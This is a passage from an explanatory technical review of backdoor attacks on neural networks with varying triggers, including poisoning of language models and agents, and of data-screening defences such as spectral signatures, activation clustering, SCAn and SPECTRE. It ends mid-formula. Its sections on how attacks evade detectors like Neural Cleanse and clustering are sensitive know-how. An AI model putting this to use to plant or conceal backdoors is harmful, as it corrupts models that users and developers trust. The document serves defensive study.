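# Detecting and removing neural network backdoors when the trigger varies between poisoned samples

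## What a backdoor is and what a defender can inspect

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden rule, learned in training, that makes the network behave as an attacker chooses when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the network works normally. Researchers first demonstrated backdoors in image classifiers in 2017 and have since planted them in speech recognisers, malware detectors and large language models. Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning, which means adding altered samples to the training data. An attacker with more access can also edit the network's parameters directly, but poisoning requires access only to the training data, much of which comes from the open web. Many defences rely on finding something that all the poisoned samples have in common, which is difficult when the trigger varies between samples.

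### How a classifier learns a second rule

A classifier takes an input such as an image and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of classes, and its answer is the class with the highest probability. A deep network computes these probabilities in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds an offset and passes the result through a non-linear function. Its outputs are called activations, and the vector of activations for a given input is that input's representation at that layer. Two images that differ in most of their pixels can have nearly the same representation.

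Training uses labelled examples. A loss function measures how far the network's prediction for each example is from the label, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights and offsets to make the total loss small. The developer then checks accuracy on a validation set, which consists of labelled examples not used in training.

This procedure treats every example alike, whoever supplied it. Suppose an attacker adds images of stop signs that have a small sticker on them and are labelled "speed limit". Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, write the total loss as a sum over the benign samples plus a sum over the poisoned ones. The network can make both sums small by learning the ordinary rule for plain signs and a second rule for signs with a sticker.

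The standard example is *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). In that paper, a backdoored model can be thought of as two parallel networks, one that classifies the image and one that detects the trigger, with a final step that can change the classification when the trigger is detected. An attacker normally can't add a second network because the user specifies the architecture. *BadNets* showed that training on poisoned data can make the user's single network do both jobs.

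Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, later wrote the BadNets patch as a formula:

x' = x(1 − m) + p m

Here x is the clean image, x' the poisoned one, m the mask and p the pattern, and the multiplication is pixel by pixel. The poisoned image keeps the original pixel where the mask is 0 and takes the pattern's pixel where it is 1. The simplest trigger in BadNets was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner of a 28 by 28 image of a handwritten digit, so the mask has one entry equal to 1 and 783 equal to 0.

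Gu and colleagues tried this trigger on all 90 ordered pairs of digits, each time training a network to classify marked images of one digit as another. A network trained without poisoned images classified 99.5% of clean digits correctly. The backdoored networks' error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher, and they gave the attacker's label to at least 99.91% of marked images. The attack worked even when poisoned images made up only 10% of the training set. It also worked on US traffic signs. With triggers about the size of a Post-it note, three backdoored detectors classified between 90% and 94% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. The researchers then stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office, and a backdoored detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

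An ordinary accuracy test misses the backdoor because its images carry no trigger. In the digit data, the bottom right corner of every unmodified image is dark, so collecting more validation images would never set off the second rule. The traffic-sign results are a partial exception. Average accuracy on clean signs was 90.0% for the detector without a backdoor and between 87.1% and 90.2% for the three with one, but the detector whose trigger was a picture of a bomb scored only 76.3% on clean speed-limit signs, compared with 88.3% for the detector without a backdoor. A user who had both detectors might have noticed the difference, but people who download a model or pay someone else to train it seldom have a backdoor-free version for comparison.

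### Terms and measures

A backdoor's target label is the class to which it sends triggered inputs. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model behaves as the attacker intended, and clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. Guo and colleagues compute the attack success rate only over test samples whose true class is not the target. If the target label is "speed limit", a model that classifies a triggered speed-limit sign as "speed limit" is correct, and counting such cases would inflate the rate. An attacker wants both the attack success rate and clean accuracy to be high, while a defender who repairs a model wants to bring the attack success rate close to zero without reducing clean accuracy.

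The poison rate is the number of poisoned samples divided by the size of the whole training set. It can understate how concentrated the poison is in a class. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 50,000 training images in ten equal classes. If an attacker adds 500 poisoned images with the same target label, they make up about 1% of the training set but about 9% of the target class. Guo and colleagues therefore define a separate rate for each class, which is the relevant figure for methods that examine training data one class at a time.

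Poisoning can also be dirty-label or clean-label. In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker takes a sample from another class, adds the trigger and changes the label to the target. The mismatch is visible to anyone who inspects the sample, as with a stop sign labelled "speed limit". In clean-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger to samples that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels alone. The network can already predict these labels from the samples' ordinary content, so it is less likely to rely on the trigger. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned samples, but it regards them as more realistic. For example, an attacker can often submit a file to a malware database but not choose its label, which antivirus software assigns.

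### Three defender positions

What a defender can do about a backdoor depends on what that defender can inspect.

| What the defender has | Detection | Filtering | Retraining | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The training data | Poisoned samples | Training samples | In full, on the samples that remain | Yes, once there is a model |
| Only the trained model | A backdoor in the model, or a trigger in an input | Live inputs | Further training on a small clean set | Yes, by pruning or fine-tuning |
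| Only inputs and outputs | A trigger in an input, sometimes a backdoor in the model | Live inputs | No | No |

A defender who holds the training data is in the best position, because they can remove the poisoned samples and retrain the model, which leaves no backdoor to repair. This works only if the filter catches nearly all the poisoned samples without discarding much good data, and retraining can be expensive.

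In the second position, a company outsources training or downloads a finished model. It can examine the weights and activations, and if it suspects a backdoor, it can refuse the model or try to repair it by pruning, which removes neurons, or fine-tuning, which continues training on new data. Fine-tuning for an unrelated purpose may not remove the backdoor. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored detector of US traffic signs and retrained its final layers on clean Swedish signs. The new model was right on 74.9% of clean images and 61.6% of triggered ones, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for an equivalent model built from a detector without a backdoor. The neurons that had responded to the trigger in the US model still responded to it in the Swedish one.

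A customer who can reach a model only through a web service is in the third position. They can reject suspicious inputs, or alter every input slightly to try to break any trigger it carries. Altering inputs reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary ones, and both methods have to be fast in an application such as driving.

Defenders in all three positions usually rely on clean reference data, a small set of samples that they trust to be free of poison. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, describes this as a standard assumption. Nearly 60% of the defences it covers act after training and 33% act during it. Few act before training or combine stages. The review argues that the field neglects the stages at which a defence could be more effective. Some of this imbalance reflects how people obtain models, though, because a user who receives a finished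 model can only act after training.

### How little poison can suffice

Poisoning rates such as the 10% in the digit experiment suggest that a large dataset offers some protection, because more clean data should dilute the poisoned samples. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of the AI developer Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each standard run used about 20 tokens, or word fragments, per parameter, so the larger models were also trained on far more clean text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the standard amount of text. They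 ran every configuration three times, which produced 72 models in total.

The simple backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger phrase. The researchers counted the attack as successful if it raised perplexity, which measures how unpredictable text is, by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which has 13 billion parameters. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker controlled 0.1% of the data, which for the largest model would be 260 million tokens, about 600 times as many.

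The pattern held in fine-tuning too. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, learned to switch from English to German on more than 80% of triggered prompts after between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. A defender who filters training data should therefore consider how many poisoned samples will get through. A filter that catches 95% of 10,000 poisoned documents still leaves 500, which was ample for the gibberish backdoor. Poisoning web data can also be cheap. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, puts the cost of poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of its approximately 400 million captioned web images, at about $60.

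The figure of 250 is not a general threshold. It is easy to teach a model to produce gibberish, and Anthropic's account of the study leaves open whether the result extends to larger models or more harmful behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter agent, a model that acts by calling software tools. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, and success became common only from about 1,000. The number of examples mattered there as well, since 750 made up almost half of one training set. The choice of examples can matter as much. In *Pick Your Poison* (2026), attack success ranged from 3% to 80% across poison sets of the same size, with the same model, clean data and trigger.

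*Phantom Transfer* (2026) is a counter-example, in which the effect of poisoning depends on the percentage of poisoned samples. In that study, 2,000 poisoned samples among 3,000 clean ones were as potent as 4,000 among 6,000. Adding clean data would help against that attack, but it can make another one worse. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), a student model trained on lists of numbers from a teacher that had been instructed to respond only in German. Each of these poisoned lists was the response to a prompt from a user with one particular name. Training on these lists alone had little effect, and even with twenty times as many, at most 4.0% of the student's responses were in German. When the training set also contained ordinary lists for other users, the student learned to reply in German to the user with that name.

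The evidence on whether such backdoors survive later training is mixed. Souly and colleagues did not put their gibberish models through the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, but they did test the language-switching backdoor. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 corrective examples cut its success rate to below 30%. Those examples paired German questions with English answers, and only a defender who already knew the hidden behaviour could target the correction so well. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead used three stages of general-purpose clean training, and the backdoor survived. The poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining text of a 4-billion-parameter agent. After all three stages, the agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of triggered prompts, and never issued it on an ordinary test of shell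 commands. The poisoned agents also got the first word of the command right 67.2% of the time, against 64.6% for an unpoisoned one, so a capability test did not reveal the poisoning. With a different trigger and only 2,500 poisoned documents, the backdoor still fired on 1.4% of prompts, though in a single training run.

### Why a uniform trigger helps a defender

If poisoned samples are this few, a defender needs some property that makes them stand out as a group. A uniform trigger, which is one fixed trigger shared by all of them, provides that property. When poisoned images are built with the patch formula from the same m and p, they all have the same pixel values inside the mask, so their average there is exactly p. Outside the mask, the average is a blur of unrelated pictures. A defender does not know in advance which images are poisoned, so in practice they are averaged together with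 clean ones, which weakens the signal in proportion to the share of clean images in the class.

A trigger that repeats across images also produces a repeated pattern in the network's representations. In the last convolutional layer of the traffic-sign networks, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons that were active only when the trigger was present. Triggered images therefore share some activity at that layer whatever else they show, and an algorithm that clusters similar activation vectors may separate them from the rest of their class.

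Even a defender without the training data can exploit a trigger that uses the same pattern on every image. Nguyen and Tran point out that the defender can search for the pattern by optimising a candidate on a set of clean images and then checking it on others. NIST observes that researchers designed most existing mitigations for image classifiers and fixed trigger patterns. A defender has to make some such assumption about the attack, because without one a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data.

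*Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2020) pointed out that defences of the time assumed a static trigger, although an attacker could vary both its pattern and its position. If the pattern depends on the image that carries it, each image has its own pattern p, and averaging the images blurs the area inside the mask along with the rest of the picture. The network's representations of these images may still be similar, because a network can produce the same internal signal in response to very different patterns.

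## The ways a trigger can differ between poisoned samples

Papers describe triggers that are not uniform as dynamic, input-aware, sample-specific or partial, and authors do not use these words consistently. "Uniform" is not much clearer, because it runs together several properties that an attacker can change one at a time. It helps to ask six separate questions about an attack:

- Is the pattern the same on every poisoned sample?
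- Does it sit in the same place?
- Does a trigger made for one sample also work on another?
- Does it work on samples of every class?
- Is the trigger in the training data the same as the one the attacker uses later?
- Is there a pattern at all, or only a property such as a writing style?

In the BadNets digit experiment, the attacker used the same bright corner pixel, with the same pattern and position, in training and afterwards. Later attacks changed some of these properties but not others. A defence usually depends on only one or two of them, so an attack that defeats one defence may fail against another. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, report that many classical methods for cleaning data or reconstructing triggers work against reusable patches but struggle when the trigger depends on the input.

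### A different pattern for each input

The simplest way to vary a trigger is to draw it at random. In one attack from *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, each image received a new random patch in one of four positions. The attack success rate was 100% on three image datasets, and clean accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. With a fixed trigger, a defender who captures one triggered image can copy the trigger onto clean images, label them correctly and retrain the model to ignore it. A single captured random patch is less useful to the defender. But the variation was still limited, because there were only four positions and any patch worked on any image.

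A sample-specific trigger depends on the input it is added to. We can write it as t = g(x), where x is the clean input and g is the trigger generator. If B is the operation that inserts a trigger, the poisoned input is B(x, g(x)). For a uniform trigger, g returns the same t for every input.

Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, require only that g return different triggers for any two different inputs. Nguyen and Tran set a stricter condition for their input-aware attack. For some fixed ε greater than zero, every pair of different inputs must satisfy

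‖g(x₁) − g(x₂)‖ / ‖x₁ − x₂‖ > ε

This excludes a generator that returns almost the same pattern for two very different images. The random patches above are not sample-specific under either definition, because they do not depend on the image.

A single generator g usually produces all the different triggers, and the model can learn to recognise whatever they have in common. In the attack by Li and colleagues, the triggers are faint noise spread over the whole image, and the noise is different for every image. However, one encoder network produces all of it, and every trigger hides the same string of characters. With 10% of the training set poisoned, the attack success rate was 99.5% on a 200-class subset of the ImageNet photograph collection. The researchers then applied triggers to images made of random pixels, and the classifier gave all of them the target label. Those images contained no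 objects, so the classifier must have been responding to what the encoder had added.

Generators can also produce less variety than an attacker intends. When Nguyen and Tran removed the part of the training objective that rewarded diversity, their generator returned the same pattern for every image. A generator in *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* made nearly identical triggers for handwritten digits until the researchers added more randomness to it. A defender should therefore check how much the triggers in an experiment varied, whatever the paper calls them.

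Even when triggers vary, the representations of the poisoned samples can form a separate group within their class. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) put 150 poisoned images into CIFAR-10 and applied SPECTRE, a filter that searches each class's representations for an outlying group. It removed 99.8% of the poisoned images with input-aware triggers and all of those with invisible sample-specific triggers. They also computed a silhouette score, which is higher when two groups separate more cleanly. It was 0.44 for the input-aware triggers, 0.39 for the invisible ones, and 0.47 for a BadNets patch, but only 0.26 for a fixed picture blended faintly into every poisoned image. In that test, a uniform trigger was harder to separate from clean data than either sample-specific one, so variation in the pixels does not reliably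 predict variation in the representations.

### Exclusivity

A trigger is exclusive if it works only on the input it was made for. In the notation above, a model f gives the target label to B(x₁, g(x₁)) but the correct label of x₁ to B(x₁, g(x₂)). Nguyen and Tran call this property non-reusability and include it in their definition of a strict input-aware attack.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, measured it when they reproduced the input-aware attack to test their own detector. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 99.4% with matching triggers. When an image carried a trigger made for a different image, the model classified it correctly 88.6% of the time. Accuracy on clean images was 93.9%, so a mismatched trigger did some harm, but it can have sent no more than 11.4% of images to a wrong class of any kind. The other three datasets gave a similar picture:

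| Dataset | Attack success, matching triggers | Correct, mismatched triggers | Correct, clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.4% | 88.6% | 93.9% |
| Traffic signs | 99.7% | 96.1% | 99.2% |
| Faces | 98.5% | 82.5% | 89.8% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 99.5% | 81.3% | 83.5% |

Exclusivity matters because many defences test a suspected trigger on other inputs. Neural Cleanse, an early method of trigger reconstruction, searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign a given label to all clean images. It reports a backdoor if the pattern for one label is abnormally small, with an anomaly index above 2. If each trigger works on only one image, no small pattern works on all images.

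To separate the effect of exclusivity from that of variation, Nguyen and Tran trained a version of their CIFAR-10 model without the step that teaches it to ignore mismatched triggers. The triggers still varied, but any of them now worked on almost any image, and Neural Cleanse easily detected the backdoor, with an index of 9.43. The full attack stayed below the threshold, so it was exclusivity rather than variation in appearance that protected the backdoor from this defence.

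A generator must vary its triggers to make them exclusive. If g returned the same trigger for every image, the matching and mismatched versions of a poisoned image would be identical, yet the model would have to give them different labels. When the researchers tried this, accuracy stayed at 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes.

Sample-specific triggers are not always exclusive. Ma and colleagues describe both the input-aware attack and the invisible one as exclusive, but the original measurements of the invisible attack only partly support this. Li and colleagues found that triggers made for one image also worked on another 23.3% of the time on ImageNet and 98.1% of the time on a dataset of faces. They suggest that the trigger generalises better across faces because most facial features are similar.

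This may help explain why papers disagree about detection. The papers that introduced the random patches and the invisible triggers both reported that their attacks evaded Neural Cleanse. *LOTUS*, by Cheng, Tao and colleagues, later tested Neural Cleanse and two similar methods on CIFAR-10. Between them, the three methods detected both attacks, but none detected the input-aware attack. The comparison favoured the defender, who had 100 clean images from the one class the attacker had targeted. Even so, the result is what one would expect if reconstruction depends on reusable triggers.

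### One warp, many pixel changes

Some attacks deform the image instead of adding anything to it. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) uses a warping field to shift each point of the image smoothly and by a small amount. The effect on the pixels depends on the image's content. A patch of plain sky hardly changes, while the edge of a wing moves slightly, so subtracting each clean image from its poisoned version would give a different result each time.

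The warping field itself is the same for every image, in training and in later attacks. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 99.55%. When images were warped with other, random fields, the model classified 93.55% of them correctly, close to its clean accuracy of 94.15%. The backdoor therefore responds to one specific warp regardless of the image, and a defender who recovered the field could activate it on any picture. However, a search for a small patch is poorly suited to finding it, because the trigger is a different kind of change.

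People also had trouble spotting the change. Forty trained participants judged whether traffic-sign images were genuine, and they were wrong 28% of the time for the warped set, compared with at most 7.7% for four earlier kinds of trigger.

The selectivity depended on training with correctly labelled images that carried other warps. Without these images, the network learned scattered pixel artefacts instead of the warp. The artefacts were regular enough for Neural Cleanse to find a very small pattern and flag the model as backdoored.

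### Triggers that work only on some inputs

A source-specific backdoor can use the same pattern in every poisoned sample, but whether the pattern has any effect depends on the class of the input. *Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a face recogniser that identifies a single crooked system administrator as the chief executive when the trigger is present. The trigger has no effect on anyone else.

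Networks do not normally learn such a narrow rule. Tang and colleagues first trained traffic-sign classifiers with 200 poisoned images (0.5% of the training set), all from one class. The models gave the target label to 54.6% of triggered images across all classes, and to 98.7% of images that showed the trigger on a background belonging to no class.

The researchers then added cover samples, training samples that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. A rule that sends every triggered image to the target label can't fit these samples, so the network has to learn to classify by the trigger and the rest of the image together. When poisoned images made up 2% of the training set and cover images 0.1%, the attack succeeded on 97.0% of triggered images from the source class and 12.1% of those from other classes. With 1% cover images, the figures were 98.0% and 4.7%.

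Cover samples make three kinds of inspection harder. A person checking their labels will find nothing wrong. Cover samples also make the representation depend less on the trigger and more on the image's own content, so poisoned samples look more like ordinary members of the target class. Finally, a search for a pattern that works on every class will find little. Neural Cleanse flagged the true target label in only 89 of the 1,376 models that Tang and colleagues trained with source-specific backdoors.

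The input-aware attack also uses correctly labelled examples to narrow the broad rule that the network would otherwise tend to learn. It trains on images that carry another image's trigger but keep their correct labels. The differently warped images serve the same purpose, but they carry a warp similar to the trigger instead of the trigger itself.

Cheng and colleagues divided the images of one class into groups and gave each group its own trigger. With four groups in CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 94.3% of the time when the trigger matched the group. In a separate experiment, Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor only after training had made both wrong triggers and combinations of triggers much less effective. After ordinary poisoning, a single trigger from the wrong group still worked 97.9% of the time on average, and the Neural Cleanse index was 5.3. Adding cover samples with wrong triggers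 reduced that rate to 19.0%, but combinations of triggers still worked 73.9% of the time, and the index was 2.2, just above the detection threshold. Further training against combinations reduced the two rates to 14.2% and 0.02%, and the index to 1.2.

This attack uses only four triggers, each a plain coloured patch, and within a group the same patch works on nearly every image. A defender who knew the groups would only have to find four ordinary backdoors. But the groups can follow features that people do not recognise, and Cheng and colleagues report that defenders who made their own groups did not guess the attacker's groups well enough to detect the attack.

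### A weaker trigger in training

An attacker can use a different trigger on the finished model than in the training data. Qi and colleagues trace this idea to work from 2017, in which the attacker poisoned the data with a fainter trigger to escape human inspection and then used the full-strength version on the finished model. Their own attacks put different parts of a trigger on different samples and also use cover samples.

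Here the poisoned samples may differ from one another, but they all contain a weakened form or a part of the same trigger. A defender who finds a few of them has a clue to the real trigger but not a copy of it. Tests that use only the training-time version may also underestimate the attack success rate, because the trigger the attacker uses later gives the model a stronger signal.

### Style and sentence structure

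In text, a trigger can be a grammatical structure rather than fixed words. HiddenKiller, an attack on text classifiers, rewrites each sentence in an unusual grammatical form while keeping its meaning. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025), a study of repair methods, describes this form as a subordinate clause followed by a comma, a noun phrase and a verb phrase. "When the lights came up, the audience cheered" and "If prices fall, small farms suffer" both have this form but share no words.

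StyleBkd, another attack covered in *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, rewrites text in the style of the Bible or of poetry, with success rates above 90%. The model has to recognise the style, which limits how well the attacker can hide it. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (2023) notes that more distinctive styles may make more effective triggers but are easier to spot as outliers. Whether a style stands out depends on the dataset, since biblical prose is much more unusual among product reviews than among sermons. According to *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024), triggers based on style or syntax are less effective than those based on particular words.

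A trigger can also be a new sentence for each text. In *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* (2021), a language model generates this sentence as a natural continuation of the input. Any sentence from that language model can activate the backdoor, so a trigger generated for one text can also work in another, as with the random image patches. The regularity these triggers share comes from the generator.

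HiddenKiller is still a common test. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) uses it with the same grammatical form as the 2025 pruning study. A good result against "syntactic triggers" may therefore cover only one sentence structure, and a defender should check whether the method was also tested on others. Researchers have also begun to study style triggers in large language models, as in *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026). The trigger in such models can even be the topic of a request, with no characteristic wording or structure.

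### Choosing what to plan for

A defender can start by considering what the attacker had access to. Someone who trains a model on outside data should plan for attacks that need only poisoned samples, including random patches, invisible sample-specific triggers, source-specific backdoors and rewritten text. Someone who downloads a finished model should also plan for attacks whose designers controlled the training, such as exclusive input-aware triggers, warping and separate triggers for groups.

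This division is not strict. Qi and colleagues used input-aware triggers in an attack that only poisoned the data, and it succeeded 97.5% of the time with 150 poisoned images. That success rate does not measure whether each trigger still worked only on the image it was made for. Attackers can also combine several kinds of variation, for example by making sample-specific triggers that work only on images from one class.

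The table lists the access each attack had in the study that introduced it or, for weaker triggers and text, in the studies described above.

| Kind of variation | What stays the same | Defensive assumption it breaks | Attacker's access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random patch in several positions | A few positions, and any patch works on any image | Poisoned samples share the same pixels in the same place | Training data |
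| Input-aware, exclusive trigger | One generator | A trigger taken from one input will work on others | Whole training process |
| Invisible sample-specific trigger | One encoder and one hidden string | The trigger is a compact pattern shared by all poisoned images | Training data |
| Image warping | One warping field | The trigger is a patch added to the image | Whole training process |
| Source-specific backdoor | One pattern | The trigger overrides the image's content, whatever its class | Training data |
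| One trigger for each group | A few patches and one rule for forming groups | Clean images from the same class all respond to one trigger | Whole training process |
| Weaker or partial trigger in training | Trigger material from a common source | Poisoned samples show the trigger the attacker will use | Training data |
| Style or syntax in text | One style or sentence structure | The trigger is a particular word or phrase | Training data |

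## Screening training data by clustering its representations

A defender who holds the training data can look for poison through the network that the data produces. A backdoored network gives triggered images the target label for different reasons from the ones it uses for ordinary members of that class, and the difference may show in its representations. Several methods exploit this with the same procedure:

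1. Train a network on the suspect data, including any poison.
2. Run every training sample through the network and record its representation at a late layer.
3. Within each class, search the representations for a second group.
4. Delete the samples in that group.
5. Train a new network from scratch on the remaining data.

The defender uses the first network only for measurement and then discards it. Step 3 relies on latent separability, the assumption that poisoned and clean samples of a class form separate clusters in representation space. A varied trigger therefore interferes with the clustering only if it also makes the representations of the poisoned samples vary.

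### Looking along one direction

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, reduced the search for a second group to a single direction in each class. Suppose the samples with a given label have representations r₁ to rₙ, with mean r̄. The defender subtracts the mean from each one, stacks the results as the rows of a matrix and computes the matrix's top right singular vector v. This is the direction, with length 1, along which the class varies most. Each sample's score is its squared projection on that direction:

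τᵢ = ((rᵢ − r̄) · v)²

If the poisoned samples lie far from the clean ones, the gap between the two groups accounts for much of the variation in the class. The vector v then points roughly along the gap, and the poisoned samples have the highest scores. The defender has to guess an upper limit on the number of poisoned samples in a class. The method deletes 1.5 times that many of the highest-scoring samples from every class, including classes with no poison.

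The size of the gap decides whether this works. Let ε be the poisoned fraction of the class and Δ the difference between the mean clean representation and the mean poisoned one. The covariance of the whole class is

Σ = (1 − ε)Σ_clean + εΣ_poison + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ

The last term, the spectral signature, adds variance of ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² along the direction of Δ and none perpendicular to it. Tran and colleagues prove that some threshold on the projection puts less than a fraction ε of each group on the wrong side if ‖Δ‖² is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is the largest variance of either group in any direction.

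Suppose a class has a background variance of 1 in every direction, and poisoning shifts 5% of its samples in the same direction by a squared distance of 100. The shift adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 100 = 4.75 to the variance in that direction, bringing it to 5.75, so v will point along it. The average score is 1.25 for clean samples and 91.25 for poisoned ones. The theorem would require a squared distance of 120 here, but its condition is sufficient, not necessary, and its constants are looser than they need to be.

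Now suppose the trigger has 16 versions, and the network shifts the samples with each version as far as before, but in a direction at right angles to the other 15. Only 0.3125% of the class then moves in each direction, which adds a variance of about 0.31 there. A real class varies much more in some directions than in others, because of differences in pose or lighting for example, so an excess of 0.31 over a background of about 1 is easy to miss. Even if v matched one of the 16 directions, it would expose only a sixteenth of the poisoned samples.

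Tran and colleagues tested fixed triggers, each a single pixel or a small shape, on CIFAR-10. When they added poisoned cars to the cat class, the largest singular value rose from 1,017 to 1,884, while the second rose only from 892 to 1,031. With 500 poisoned images, the filter left at most seven in any run on their main network. The retrained networks gave triggered images the attacker's label at most one percentage point more often than a network trained without poisoned data. The same calculation on raw pixels failed because only the network's representations amplify the trigger.

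In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found that two versions of the trigger were enough to make the method fail. They also used 500 poisoned images on CIFAR-10. The attack success rate after filtering and retraining was 0.4% when all the poisoned images had the same altered pixel. It was 91.4% when half had one pixel altered and half another, and the later attack used both pixels together.

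A uniform trigger does not guarantee detection either, because the shift in representations may be small. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the poisoned images carry no visible trigger. Each target class contained 100 poisoned images, and the filter flagged 135 images per class. For most pairs of classes, it caught none of the poisoned images, while flagging 135 images at random would have caught about 15.

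One possible remedy is to rank samples along more than one singular vector, as *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) does for models that process source code. Researchers are still tuning the method for these models, as in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025).

### Testing for two groups

Activation clustering uses several directions at once. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues) reduces the last hidden layer's activations to ten numbers per sample with independent component analysis, a technique for separating mixed signals. It then splits each class in two with k-means, which places two centres, assigns each sample to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its samples, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing.

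This always produces two clusters, whether or not the class contains poison, so the defender needs a way to judge them. Chen and colleagues propose three:

- **Size.** Clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, while poison splits off in proportion to its share of the class.
- **Silhouette score.** Poisoned classes usually scored at least 0.15 and clean ones at most 0.11, but two of the ten poisoned classes scored only 0.10 and 0.09.
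- **Reclassification.** The defender trains another network without the suspect cluster and uses it to classify the samples left out. It gives clean samples their existing label and poisoned ones the label of the class they came from.

Reclassification was the most reliable of the three but requires an extra round of training. It also reveals the original class of the poisoned samples, so the defender can correct their labels and continue training instead of retraining from scratch. On handwritten digits, this took 14 passes through the corrected samples, while retraining took 80 passes through the full dataset.

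With 10% of each digit class poisoned, clustering the network's representations separated clean from poisoned samples with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. The method also worked when the poisoned samples came from three source classes and when the target class combined three digits. All the poisoned images in these tests had the same trigger, though, so the results don't show whether the method works when the trigger varies.

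The poison also made up at least 10% of the target class, and a much smaller group has little influence on where k-means puts its centres. Qi and colleagues used 150 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, about 3% of the target class. Activation clustering removed none of them, even when every poisoned image had the same faint picture blended into it. With 300 poisoned images, it removed 85.3% of them.

Tang and colleagues designed their method, SCAn, to find source-specific backdoors, whose poisoned samples lie closer to the clean ones. It treats each representation as the sum of two parts:

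r = μ_c + e

Here μ_c is the identity of class c, such as a particular person's face, and e is variation, such as pose and expression. SCAn assumes that e has the same distribution in every class, because different people turn their heads and smile in much the same ways. It estimates μ_c and e with an expectation-maximisation algorithm, which alternates between estimating them for each sample and updating the distributions they come from.

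SCAn then uses a likelihood-ratio test to measure how much better two groups with different means fit each class than a single group does. Both groups have the covariance of e. Sharing this covariance across classes makes the test more sensitive, because data from the other classes help estimate how widely a clean class should spread in each direction. A small gap between the two means can then count as evidence of two groups if it lies in a direction where classes normally vary little.

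The method needs clean reference data, and Tang and colleagues tried amounts from 10% of the training set down to 1%. They developed the method for tasks such as recognising faces and traffic signs, where the assumption about variation is plausible. It is less plausible for a class that combines very different objects, because such a class could look like two groups even without poison. The test also models the poisoned samples as one group with one mean, which would fit badly if different triggers moved samples in many directions.

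An attacker can defeat SCAn without varying the trigger. *CASSOCK* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2022) made a source-specific trigger from features typical of the target class, which kept the poisoned representations within the normal range for that class. SCAn's detection rate fell below 3%. But the attack also changed the training objective, which someone who only supplies data cannot do.

### Measuring distance against clean variation

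SPECTRE, the method of Hayase and colleagues, addresses the weakness shown in the 16-direction example. The spectral signatures method uses the direction in which the class varies most, but natural variation often dominates that direction. If the defender knew the mean and covariance of the clean samples, they could rescale the representations so that clean data varied equally in every direction, and an unusual shift in any direction would stand out.

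SPECTRE estimates these quantities from the poisoned data itself. It first projects the representations onto their top k singular directions, because the 5,000 images in a CIFAR-10 class are too few to estimate a covariance in the thousands of dimensions of the original representations. It then applies robust estimators, which limit how much a small set of corrupted samples can distort the result. With the estimated clean mean μ̂ and covariance Σ̂, it rescales each projected representation:

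r̃ = Σ̂^(−1/2)(r − μ̂)

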